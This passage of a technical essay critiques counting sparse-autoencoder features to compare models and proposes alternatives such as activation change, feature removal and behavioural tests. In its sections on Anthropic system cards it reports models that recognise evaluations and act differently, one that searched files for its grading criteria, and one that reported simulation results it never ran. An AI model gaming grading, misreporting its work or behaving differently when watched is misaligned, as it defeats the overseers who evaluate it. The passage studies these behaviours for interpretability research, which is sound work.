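A simple model of refusal illustrates the second case. Let a single feature measure how harmful a request seems, with strength $f$, and let later layers turn it into a probability of refusing:

$$P(\text{refuse})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(wf-b)}}$$

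The weight $w$ sets how strongly the later layers respond to the feature, and $b$ sets the threshold for that response. Suppose the feature's strength is 2 on a harmful request and 1.2 on a harmless one that sounds similar, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. These two strengths are the same in every row of the table.

| Weight $w$ | Threshold $b$ | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
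|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 27% | 14% |
| 3 | 3 | 95% | 65% |
| 6 | 9.6 | 92% | 8% |

From the first row to the second, the model acts on the feature much more, but it also refuses most harmless requests. It acts well only in the third row. The number of safety features stays at one throughout. All of the improvement comes from layers after the one that contains the feature, so a dictionary for that layer would not show it.

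Real fine-tuning may also work mostly through features that a model already has, and emergent misalignment seems to be an example. Wang and colleagues used one dictionary of 2.1 million features to read GPT-4o before and after training on bad advice, so the number of features was fixed and only their activity could change. The toxic persona feature became more active in all the misaligned models they examined, and the size of the increase separated every misaligned model from every aligned one.

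The size of the increase in a feature's activity was a much poorer guide to whether the feature mattered. Wang and colleagues took the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most, strengthened each in turn, and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment. The toxic persona feature had the tenth-largest increase, and none of the nine features ranked above it were among the ten they kept. In the four models that Vetter and colleagues studied, how much a feature's activity had changed did not correlate with how well it worked for steering.

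In experiments by Wang and colleagues, features with related labels had different effects. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire did cause factual errors. Counting both as "misalignment features" would combine two different problems in one total.

Emergent misalignment is a change in what a model tends to do. GPT-4o could presumably write like a villain if asked, even before the bad training. The tendency was also easy to reverse, since 35 training steps on secure code almost eliminated the misalignment caused by insecure code. These experiments are therefore better evidence about behaviour than about ability. But the SimPO study's claims about safety are also about behaviour, so a large change in behaviour without any change in the number of features counts against them.

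The premise also fails when a feature matches a topic closely but contributes little to the model's performance. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues deleted units from image-recognition networks and found that a unit's selectivity for one class of picture was a poor guide to how much the network's accuracy depended on that unit.

Hoang and colleagues asked whether a feature in a language model has the same effect each time it is active. They removed one feature at a time on many texts, recorded how the scores of all possible next words changed, and checked whether the changes pointed in the same direction. Across the three dictionaries, 10,632 of the features selected for the city task were active on enough texts to analyse. Only 25 of them, or 0.2%, had one consistent effect. Depending on the dictionary, between 14% and 36%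 had effects with some simpler structure, usually spread over several directions. Of the 239 features selected for the other four tasks, three had one consistent effect.

A feature can be useful even if its effect varies between prompts. For example, a feature that helps the model copy a word should raise the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. Groups of such features can matter a great deal to a task, as the earlier table shows. But if one safety feature can have different effects in different conversations, it makes little sense to count it as one unit of safety.

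### Checking the counts against votes

Even if both premises fail as general rules, feature counts could still track abilities in practice. Researchers test such claims by checking construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains that scores should correlate with tests of similar things and only with those. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) notes that a test can leave out part of the ability, or its scores can depend on something irrelevant. A count of model-specific features risks both errors, because it leaves out everything the model shares with its base version and depends on how the dictionary happens to divide concepts.

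Boughorbel and colleagues provide one independent measure, the LMArena ratings of the two models, taken from the live leaderboard on 18 September 2025. The site turns votes into Elo ratings, where a lead of $d$ points means an expected win rate of $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$. Only three of the published feature categories clearly match a kind of prompt on the leaderboard.

| Feature category | Change in share (reconstructed count) | Kind of prompt | Elo change | With style control |
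|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | +151.7% (2 to 4) | Instruction following | +12 | +8 |
| Multilingual processing | +57.3% (4 to 5) | Chinese | +40 | +27 |
| | | German | +34 | +27 |
| | | Russian | +25 | +15 |
| Code generation | −28.1% (7 to 4) | Coding | +19 | +6 |
| No such category | | Maths | +10 | −12 |
| | | Overall | +20 | +15 |

Instruction following had one of the two largest increases in features, but its rating rose by only 12 points, the second-smallest gain among the ten kinds of prompt in the paper. With that gain, people would prefer the SimPO model's answer to the instruction-tuned model's about 51.7% of the time, or 51.2% with style control. Coding features decreased, but the coding rating rose. Boughorbel and colleagues say the decline in code and maths features "is reflected in the LMArena score", but the only decline in these ratings is in maths with style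 control, which none of their categories covers.

Each category's share of features is relative to the others, so it may be fairer to compare each rating's gain with the overall gain. The coding rating rose 1 point less than the overall rating without style control and 9 points less with it, which fits the smaller share of code features. But the instruction-following rating also rose less than the overall rating, by 8 and 7 points, despite that category's much larger share of features. The multilingual category, which gained one feature, fits best, since the Chinese and German ratings rose more than the overall rating with or without style control.

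Three categories are too few to show whether feature counts track ratings. The rank correlation between change in features and change in Elo, using the average of the three languages, is −0.5 without style control and +0.5 with it. Even a perfect match between the two rankings would occur by chance one time in six. A study would need about 29 categories to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. The SimPO taxonomy has 30, so a separate behavioural test for each would be about enough for this pair of models. To show that the method works more generally, researchers would have to count features in many models and check whether those with more instruction-following features follow instructions better.

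The ratings also have problems. The paper gives no margins of error for them, and differences of a few points may be noise. People vote for the answer they prefer, which may not be the one that followed the instructions. As *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out, benchmark results are not the same as the capability behind them. When two measures disagree, either could be wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, but feature counts have been tested far less than benchmarks.

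The table therefore contradicts the paper's account of coding and doesn't support the idea that SimPO helped most with following instructions, but it doesn't refute the idea that feature counts track capabilities. A test with instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required format, would be much more informative than votes.

### Counts as clues

A defender of feature counts could give up both premises and still use the counts to choose which capabilities to test, in the exploratory way described earlier. Testing would still be needed to establish whether those capabilities had changed.

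There is good evidence that individual features can be useful in this way. Wang and colleagues say that their dictionary immediately gave them hypotheses to test. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the prompts designed to reveal misalignment, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. The toxic persona feature also became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though their evaluation found no misaligned answers at that level.

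Vetter and colleagues chose 126 features across four models, mainly because their activity had changed and their labels sounded relevant. About a fifth of them (25) caused coherent misalignment when strengthened, while random features from the same pool almost never did. Choosing features this way can still save a lot of work if each one takes little effort to test.

Both studies succeeded by reading and testing individual features, though, and neither counted features by category. They also had an easier task than the SimPO study. Wang and colleagues point out that they already knew which behaviour they were looking for, that a model could easily grade it, and that they were studying the effects of a brief fine-tuning run. So the evidence that features can provide clues only partly applies to category counts.

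Category counts are useful clues only if abilities whose counts changed differ between the models more often than other abilities do. Each clue must also lead to a prediction that could fail. For example, the drop in hallucination-detection features could lead to the prediction that the model "finds fewer of the false statements planted in its own earlier answers", which is testable, whereas "less self-monitoring" is too vague. The researchers would have to write down these predictions before running the tests and report both failures and successes.

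The SimPO study lists ten categories among its top changes, and each provides one such prediction. If the models differed on all ten tests and the counts predicted the direction no better than a coin toss, at least nine predictions would be right about 1% of the time and at least eight about 5% of the time. Testing the other 20 categories as well would show whether the ten listed were more likely to reveal a difference between the models.

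## Other ways to sum up what changed

Suppose researchers train one dictionary on a model before further training and another on the same model afterwards. The first dictionary has one refusal feature, active on 2% of tokens at an average strength of 5. The second has three, each active on 0.5% of tokens at the same average strength. Removing the refusal features from either version of the model lowers its refusal rate on a set of harmful requests by 30 percentage points.

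| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of features | 1 | 3 | +200% |
| Total activation per token | 0.02 × 5 = 0.100 | 3 × 0.005 × 5 = 0.075 | −25% |
| Effect of removing the group | 30 points | 30 points | none |

All three results are correct. The count rose because the second dictionary divides refusal more finely. Activation can fall without any loss of effect if the old feature was also active on tokens where it made no difference. The third measure shows how much refusing depends on these features, not how often the model refuses. Removing them could have lowered the refusal rate from 90% to 60% in the first version and from 70% to 40% in the second, which is a 30-point drop in both.

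There are several alternatives to counting, and each avoids some of its problems.

| Alternative | What it measures for a category | Problems it avoids | Problems that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation change | Average strength on the same prompts, in one dictionary | Cut-offs, differences between dictionaries | Choice of prompts, labels, new concepts |
| Explained variance | How much of the activations the features rebuild | Equal weight for large and tiny features | Weak link to behaviour |
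| Group removal | Behaviour with and without the features | Splitting, no link to behaviour | Labels, incomplete groups |
| Subspace overlap | Whether two sets of features cover the same region | Different directions for the same region | No measure of more or less |
| Pooling across seeds | Features that recur in several runs | Much of the noise between runs | Dictionary size, labels |
| Performance-linked features | Text that one model predicts better | No link to performance | Splitting, seeds, labels |
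| Comparing outputs | Differences in what the models write | All problems with dictionaries | Differences that don't appear in the outputs |
| Behavioural test | Difference in score on a task | All problems with features | Differences nobody thought to test |

### One dictionary and the same prompts

The change closest to counting is to keep one dictionary, run both models on the same text, and measure how much more active each feature has become. For a category $C$ and $T$ tokens, the total change is

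$$\Delta_C=\sum_{j\in C}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(f_j^{\text{after}}(t)-f_j^{\text{before}}(t)\Big)$$

Both models have the same list of features, so no feature has to be tested for being exclusive to one model, and retraining the dictionary can't create a difference between the lists. Each feature has a single label, so the labels can't be more accurate for one model's list than for the other's.

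Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 contains the most detailed published use of this approach on a commercial model. Anthropic trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot, a copy of the model saved partway through post-training (the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant). The researchers checked that the SAE worked on other snapshots by confirming that its reconstruction error and number of active features stayed stable. They then compared an early snapshot with the final model on eight sets of text and, for six of those sets, published the ten features that had increased most.

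The transfer check is necessary because a dictionary trained on one snapshot may lack a concept that appears later. But the check can miss rare concepts. If a new concept doubled the error on one token in a thousand, the average error would rise by only 0.1%.

Four of the published lists come from tests that tempt the model to misbehave, for example by blackmailing someone or deleting evidence. A feature for "fake or suspicious content" was among the top five on all four. Features for machine-generated text, fictional content and writing about AI safety also appeared on some of them. Anthropic interprets this to mean that the model had come to represent these scenarios more strongly as artificial.

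On one of the four sets, the researchers measured activity only on the prompts, so both snapshots processed the same text. On the other three they included the replies, and a model that writes "this looks like a test" will activate a feature for fakery by processing its own words. The prompts-only result is therefore better evidence that the model's interpretation of the scenario had changed.

Two further sets of text served as controls. Feature activity hardly changed on ordinary pretraining documents. It changed a lot on random chat questions, but mainly in features for conversation format, such as the colon after "Human". Without the chat control, someone could easily mistake a general change in how the model handles chat formatting for one specific to the misbehaviour tests.

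Language models wrote most of the labels, and people replaced the labels of selected features. In the four lists from the misbehaviour tests, 13 of the 40 entries have human labels, while the lists for flattery and random chat have none. The features that interested the researchers therefore got more careful labels than the rest. Even a human label can fail to explain a result. For example, people labelled the feature that increased most on the financial-crime scenarios as sexual role-play. It may have increased because it also responds to other kinds of role-play.

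Counting the entries by category would have put formatting first and hidden the main finding. Four of the ten features in the prompts-only list concern formatting, code or word fragments, three concern harmful requests or refusals, and two concern fake or machine-generated text. Anthropic instead picked out the features that suggested a hypothesis and tested them.

The researchers steered the model away from 14 directions, one at a time: the four features just described, six other features related to fiction or simulation, and four directions calculated from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". On 100 prompts, the unsteered model took no harmful actions and remarked more than 80% of the time that it was being tested. Steering away from any of the 14 directions made such remarks significantly less common. Steering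 away from some of them also led to harmful actions, on up to 8% or 9% of the prompts. Steering with ten random features, at the same strength as the other features, reduced the remarks less and never led to a harmful action.

These controls make it unlikely that just any strong disturbance would have produced the same result. But the effect depended on the scenario. On 50 prompts about sabotaging research, steering produced harmful actions in only one or a few cases, and on the financial-crime prompts it produced none. Anthropic also mentions that a direction might combine awareness of being tested with a tendency to behave ethically, though the examples that activate the features make this less likely.

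Anthropic sampled 1,000 replies from an earlier snapshot without steering and set aside those that mentioned a test. The activity of the four features predicted harmful replies among the rest only slightly better than chance. So a feature can become more active during training and affect behaviour when steered, but still explain little about why the model behaves well on one occasion and badly on another.

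The increase in activation isn't evidence of a new capability either. Anthropic suspects that the model could already recognise tests near the start of post-training, and that further training made this recognition more prominent. The UK AI Security Institute separately found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not especially good at recognising tests when asked to, compared with earlier models.

### What Anthropic did in 2026

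Anthropic's later system cards make less use of changes in features. The February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes SAE features as one of several practical tools for investigating behaviour, along with methods that trace computations or translate activations into words.

In April, for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic listed concepts such as deception and cheating on tasks and found SAE features for them. The researchers then flagged training transcripts where any of these features peaked above the 99th percentile of a calibration set. With 50 independent features, this would falsely flag about 40% of ordinary transcripts, so Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded those in which the model was only reading or writing fiction about the concept. People reviewed the most worrying ones. In one transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model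 searched the file system for the criteria used to grade its work.

This procedure finds individual episodes but doesn't measure how the model changed. Anthropic did try to explain why some overly aggressive behaviour increased during post-training. It had some success tracing the behaviour to training data that rewarded it, but found it difficult to attribute the change to more general internal mechanisms. Anyone who uses a category count to sum up a change assumes that such an attribution is possible.

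In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, the measure of test awareness uses no SAE features. The researchers scored each transcript by its activations along three directions, each calculated from contrasting prompts, and estimated

$$P(\text{score of a test transcript}>\text{score of a real transcript})$$

where 0.5 means that the scores don't distinguish the two. They also asked the model how likely each transcript was to be a test. Both methods distinguished fully simulated scenarios from real use, but for more realistic scenarios the result depended on the method. A number like this is easier to interpret than a change in feature counts, because it answers one question that the researchers fixed in advance.

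By September, a Claude-based investigator was reading transcripts using a "natural language autoencoder", which turns the activations at a token into a written explanation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a model that reported the results of a simulation it had never run. The explanations at those tokens described the results as invented. This analysis used activations from only one early snapshot, so it doesn't compare models. The explanations can also include made-up details, as Anthropic warned in April about an earlier version of the method.

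### Weighting features by size

A count gives the same weight to a feature that is active everywhere and one that is almost never active. Adding up the lengths of the features' directions, their decoder norms, doesn't reliably correct this. Many researchers rescale every direction to length 1, as Gerasimov and colleagues did after training, which makes the sum equal to the count. In a crosscoder the lengths vary, but they have no fixed scale, because doubling a feature's strength on every text and halving the lengths of its directions leaves the reconstruction unchanged. This rescaling changes a sum over different features, but not the relative decoder norm, which compares two directions that share the same strengths.

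Multiplying each feature's strength by the length of its direction solves the problem of scale. It is better still to add up the features as vectors, and measure what the whole category contributes to the activations:

$$W_C=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big\|\sum_{j\in C}f_j(t)\,d_j\Big\|_2^2$$

In the earlier example of pigs and mammals, a dictionary with two separate features had a total strength of 2, and a dictionary with one combined feature had a total strength of 1.41. Both dictionaries contribute the vector (1, 1), so $W_C$ is 2 in each case. Splitting one feature into several also leaves $W_C$ unchanged if the pieces together reproduce the original.

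A related measure is the drop in explained variance when the category's features are missing from the reconstruction:

$$\text{EV}=1-\frac{\sum_t\|h_t-\hat h_t\|_2^2}{\sum_t\|h_t-\bar h\|_2^2},\qquad \text{drop}_C=\text{EV}-\text{EV}_{-C}$$

Here $h_t$ is the model's activation vector on token $t$, $\hat h_t$ is its reconstruction, and $\bar h$ is the average activation vector. The drops for different categories don't add up to the total. Suppose two features from different categories, each of strength 1, have unit-length directions with a cosine similarity of 0.6 and together reconstruct an activation exactly. Removing either one leaves a squared error of 1, but removing both leaves an error of 3.2. Percentages of a whole calculated from these drops therefore depend on how similar the categories' feature directions are.

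Variance also exaggerates changes in strength. If training makes a concept 50% stronger without changing how often it occurs, $W_C$ rises by 125%, because it depends on the square of the strength.

Some evidence suggests that explained variance tracks importance for the model, since removing stable features from GPT-2 damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions. But an average over ordinary text can miss effects on something as rare as a refusal. If removing a group of features raised the next-token loss (how badly the model predicts text) by 2 on the first word of every refusal, and those words made up one token in 10,000, the average loss would rise by only 0.0002.

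### Removing a whole category

For claims about behaviour, it is more direct to remove the category's features while the model is running and see what happens. The activations become

$$h'=h-\sum_{j\in C}f_j\,d_j$$

and the effect of the category is $E_C=R(h)-R(h')$, where $R$ is a measure of behaviour such as the refusal rate. It no longer matters whether refusal has one feature or three, as long as all of them are in the group. Near-duplicates make no difference either, because the researcher removes them together.

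An incomplete group is a serious problem, however. If the dictionary has moved part of refusal into features labelled as chemistry or malware, removing the safety category leaves those features in place, along with anything the dictionary failed to reconstruct. A small effect may therefore mean that the category matters little to the behaviour, or that the group is missing some relevant features.

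A group can also contain features with opposite effects. In the April 2026 analysis of Mythos Preview, features related to breaking rules made harmful actions more likely in some contexts and less likely in others, apparently because they also made the model more aware that it was doing something wrong. If one feature raises the refusal rate by 20 points and another lowers it by 20, removing both may leave the rate unchanged. Reporting results separately for each kind of prompt would help reveal these opposing effects.

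The comparison needs random control groups whose features are about as active as those in the category. Gerasimov and colleagues similarly roughly matched the total activity of their stable and unstable groups. With ten random groups, a test that uses only the ranking gives a p-value of 1/11, or about 0.09, even when the category has a larger effect than every control. Nineteen groups would be enough to reach 0.05.

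Steering the model towards or away from a category also requires choosing a steering strength. Anthropic adjusted the strength by trial and error in the Sonnet 4.5 tests. Too little had no effect, too much made the replies incoherent, and long conversations needed a lower strength than single prompts. Two models may also tolerate different strengths. Removal avoids this choice because each feature's own activity determines how much to subtract.

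The measurements must be precise enough to compare two models. Suppose the refusal rate falls from 90% to 60% in one model and from 70% to 40% in the other, with 200 prompts in each condition. If the four sets of replies are independent, the difference between the two effects has a standard error of about 6 points. A finding of "no change in the effect" would then rule out only changes larger than about 12 points. With 2,000 prompts in each condition, that threshold falls to about 4 points.

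### Comparing regions, or pooling several runs

An analyst who wants to know whether two dictionaries describe the same thing can compare the regions their features span, since these are more reproducible than the features themselves. Let the columns of $U$ and $V$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the two regions, and let $r$ be the number of dimensions in the smaller region. The overlap is

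$$\text{overlap}=\frac{1}{r}\,\|U^{\top}V\|_F^2$$

where the double bars with subscript $F$ mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The overlap is 0 if the regions are at right angles and 1 if the larger one contains the smaller. Two sets of three features that span the same three-dimensional space have an overlap of 1 even if none of their individual directions match.

Large regions overlap by chance. The expected overlap between two random regions is the number of dimensions in the larger one divided by the number in the whole space, so two regions that each took up 60% of the space would overlap by 60% on average. Gerasimov and colleagues report that, by one measure, the unstable features in GPT-2 occupied 59% to 65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable features. Overlap is much more informative for a small category. Two random sets of nineteen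 directions among the 3,584 dimensions of the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would overlap by only about 0.5%.

Overlap helps show whether training added new safety directions or reused old ones, at least for models that share a base, because their activation spaces are roughly comparable. It can't support a claim like "+32.8%" because it doesn't measure how strong a category is or which model has more of it. It also requires labels, since someone has to decide which features belong to the safety region.

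Pooling still uses features as the units but keeps only those that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues combined the features of several GPT-2 dictionaries, removed near-duplicates, and built new dictionaries of 16,384 features from the ones most likely to reappear. After brief further training, the new dictionaries explained nearly as much variance as ordinary ones and did about as well on a standard set of tests. Dictionaries built from the features least likely to reappear did much worse. A modest number of runs was enough for stable features to dominate.

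For model diffing, an analyst could train five crosscoders on each pair of models and count only the exclusive features that appear in at least four. The labels would probably improve as well, because 4.5 times as many stable features as unstable ones had labels with perfect scores. However, the count would be biased towards common concepts, because stable features are active more than twice as often as unstable ones. A category with many rare concepts would lose more of its features. If fine-tuning made a rare concept more common, its feature might reappear more reliably and enter the count for that reason alone.

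### Features tied to performance

Another option is to build the performance of the two models into the features. Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BEHAVIORBOX*, did this with about 80 million words of web pages, books, code and academic papers. They represented each word by 768 numbers that describe its context, calculated by a separate model, plus the probability that each of the two compared models gave to that word:

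$$x_w=\big(e_w,\;p_{w,1},\;p_{w,2}\big)$$

They trained an SAE with 3,000 features on these vectors, weighting the two probabilities to make up 70% of the total magnitude. As a result, a feature tends to group words that occur in similar contexts and that one model predicts better than the other. They kept a feature only if, among the words that activated it most, the median difference in probability was more than 0.1 or one model's probability was typically more than 2.7 times the other's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled the features and checked the labels, and the researchers corrected or discarded bad labels.

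The features describe narrow differences. For example, Llama 2 13B was better than the 7B version at predicting dialect in novels, and the chat version of the 7B model was better than its base version at predicting "were" in phrases like "if you were". To see whether such differences also appear when the models write freely, Tjuatja and Neubig chose eight strings, such as tabs and commas, and predicted which of two 13B models would use each more often. Six predictions held at the 5% level in 500 texts from each model, and three of those would remain significant after a correction for testing eight strings.

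The number of features was a poor guide to overall performance. Perplexity, a standard measure of performance, is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words.

| Comparison | Perplexity | Features favouring first model | Features favouring second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and 13B | 9.86 and 8.77 | 5 | 8 |
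| OLMo 2 7B and 13B | 9.80 and 8.76 | 5 | 8 |
| Llama 2 7B, base and chat | 9.86 and 13.91 | 9 | 17 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base and DPO | 9.80 and 12.76 | 7 | 2 |

The Llama chat model predicts this text much worse than its base version does, yet the chat model does better on almost two-thirds of the features. Tjuatja and Neubig found the most features when they compared Llama with OLMo models of the same size, although those pairs had the most similar perplexities.

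Near-duplicates also affect the counts. Four of the five features that favour the smaller OLMo model describe references to illustrations in HTML files, with identical differences in probability. Of the nine that favour the Llama base model, five concern the sources of digitised texts and three concern double commas in parish records. Merging each of these groups, and one duplicate on the chat side, changes the counts from 9 base and 17 chat features to 3 and 16. Results also varied with the random seed. Tjuatja and Neubig suggest that different runs may find different but equally correct sets of features, and that one could combine them.

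Even here, a feature's label can be wrong about where the models differ. One of the features that favour Llama 2 13B is labelled "Descriptions of landscape features and human interactions with natural and cultivated environments". After the researchers removed the words that didn't fit the label, the median difference in probability was only 0.003, so most of the advantage had come from those words.

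Adding up the differences in performance would avoid the counting problem. If $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the perplexities of the two models on $N$ words, then

$$\log\frac{P_1}{P_2}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{w}\log\frac{p_{w,2}}{p_{w,1}}$$

An analyst could assign every word to one category and sum the right-hand side within each. For the Llama base and chat models, the categories would add up to −0.345, and splitting a category would divide its contribution without changing the total. The category sums would show where the chat model predicts text better or worse. They wouldn't measure how well the model carries out a request, because predicting the next word of an existing document is a different task from writing a useful answer.

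### Comparing what the models write

Another approach is to compare only the models' outputs. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, from February 2026, tests a method in which a language model reads two models' replies to the same 1,000 prompts and lists the differences. The method groups similar differences, and a language model condenses each group into one hypothesis, such as "model A uses more tables". The study compares this with an SAE-based method, in which a third model reads the same replies and the researchers look for features that are active more often on one model's text. Neither method examines the internals of the two models being compared, so the result doesn't show how a crosscoder would perform.

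A language model then judges each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. For each pair of replies, the verdict $J$ is 1 if the described difference is present in the predicted direction, −1 if it is present in the opposite direction, and 0 if it is absent. Frequency and accuracy are

$$f=\frac{\#\{J\neq 0\}}{n},\qquad \text{acc}=\frac{\#\{J=1\}}{\#\{J\neq 0\}}$$

Reporting both frequency and accuracy is useful because very different results can have the same combined score, $f\,(2\,\text{acc}-1)$. A model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice in 3.4% of the comparisons, and the hypothesis was right every time, for a score of 3.4%. A hypothesis that applied to every pair of replies but was right 51.7% of the time would also score 3.4%.

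In three experiments, the two methods' hypotheses were about equal in frequency, accuracy and interest. The method without an SAE produced more general descriptions. For example, when comparing two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, it produced the hypothesis that the newer one organises information in tables, while the SAE method produced the hypothesis that it uses more pipe and hyphen characters. A direct check confirmed that the share of replies with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. Only the method without an SAE detected that the model trained on financial advice wrote shorter replies, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

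Both methods missed the planted change in a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to assume that the user is a woman, though they found real side effects of the training, such as shorter, less detailed answers. The model never stated the assumption in its replies to these prompts, so neither method could detect it. The study suggests that access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it. This is the best argument for continuing to look inside models, but it supports searching for hidden changes more than counting them.

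Rare changes can be made easier to find if the models' logits are available. These are the raw scores that a model gives to each possible next token before turning them into probabilities. In the Sonnet 4.5 tests, Anthropic also sampled text from exaggerated scores:

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}}=\ell_{\text{new}}+\alpha\,(\ell_{\text{new}}-\ell_{\text{old}})$$

If the odds of one word against another rise from 1 in 1,000 in the old model to 1 in 100 in the new one, amplifying the change with $\alpha=1$ raises them to 1 in 10. The amplified model more often mentioned being tested, and did so earlier. It was also blunter with users who were wrong about facts, sometimes offering them a "reality check". The method shows the direction of a model's change, but the model would not normally give the amplified replies.

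Comparing outputs doesn't remove the problems with categories. If someone sorted the hypotheses into safety, language and coding and counted them, the counts would depend on how finely the language model had divided the differences. The choice of prompts matters too. The study used ordinary chatbot conversations, which might contain few opportunities to show a change in, say, medical advice.

### A test for each category

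A claim that a model has become safer or better at following instructions is easiest to check by testing that ability before and after the change and reporting the difference in scores, $s_{\text{after}}-s_{\text{before}}$, with a margin of error. The Sonnet 4.5 system card reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a harmless response to 99.29% of requests that broke Anthropic's usage rules, compared with 98.22% for Claude Sonnet 4, a statistically significant improvement. It refused 0.02% of harmless requests on sensitive topics, compared with 0.15%, though this difference was within the margin of error. The second result shows that the model didn't improve on the first test by refusing more of everything.

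For the five percentages in the SimPO study's abstract, the tests could be:

- **Safety:** harmful requests, along with harmless ones that sound similar.
- **Multilingual ability:** the same tasks in several languages, including Japanese and Korean.
- **Instruction following:** word limits and formats that a program can check.
- **Self-reference:** questions about the model's nature and abilities, and a count of unprompted remarks about itself.
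- **Hallucination management:** questions with known answers, some of them unanswerable, and false statements planted in the model's earlier replies.

Each test would need about 900 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 80% to 85%. The SimPO study would have needed about as many features to detect its published change in safety. Researchers can write more prompts, but the crosscoder determines how many exclusive features there are.

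Targeted tests can miss unexpected changes, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Internal evidence can help with both problems, so the methods work best together. Comparing outputs or activations can suggest what to test, testing can measure the change, and removing a group of features can show whether they contribute to it.

### A reporting standard for counts

Some researchers will still want to count features, because a count is cheap once they have a labelled dictionary. A published count should then come with the following:

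1. **Raw numbers.** Give the number of features in each category, the total for each model, the number without a category, and an interval for each change in share.
2. **Several seeds and sizes.** Train at least five crosscoders at each of two dictionary sizes for every pair of models, and report the whole range of results.
3. **Audited labels.** Have people check the labels without knowing which model each feature came from, and report the error rates for each model separately.
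4. **A taxonomy fixed in advance.** Define the categories before sorting the exclusive features, and show how the result changes under at least one alternative taxonomy.
5. **A null comparison.** Repeat the whole procedure on models that don't differ in the relevant way.
6. **A held-out behavioural check.** Test the predicted change on prompts that played no part in selecting or labelling the features.

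The simplest null comparison puts two identical copies of a model into one crosscoder, like the earlier control with two copies of Llama 3.1 8B. This is worth doing, but it is too easy a test to reveal much about noise. For a design like the SimPO study's, the previously proposed rerun with a new seed is more informative.

A harder test uses a trivially fine-tuned copy. For example, researchers could briefly train the instruction-tuned model on its own replies and confirm with behavioural tests that its abilities haven't changed. The copy's activations will differ slightly from the original's, so the crosscoder could pick up differences that don't matter.

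The null comparisons also provide a threshold. Suppose there are $m$ of them, and the logarithm of the ratio between the two safety shares has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $s$. At the 5% level, a real comparison stands out if

$$\left|\log\frac{s_{\text{after}}}{s_{\text{before}}}\right|>t_{m-1}\,s\,\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{m}}$$

where $t_{m-1}$ is the critical value of Student's t distribution. With five null comparisons, the right-hand side is about $3.04\,s$. The published safety change has a logarithm of 0.284, so it would stand out only if $s$ were below about 0.093, which means that safety shares typically varied by no more than 9% or so between null runs. The earlier estimate from the stability of individual features was 15% to 25% for lists of this length.

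Using five seeds at two sizes for two pairs of models requires training 20 crosscoders, not counting any null comparisons. If a laboratory can't afford that, the money is better spent on behavioural tests. Alongside the held-out check, the researchers should ask a language model to compare the two models' replies without any information about features, because a count adds little if it only points to differences that are obvious from the replies. If the safety count rises but the model refuses no more harmful requests than before, the researchers should report the rise as a difference between dictionaries, not as an improvement in safety.
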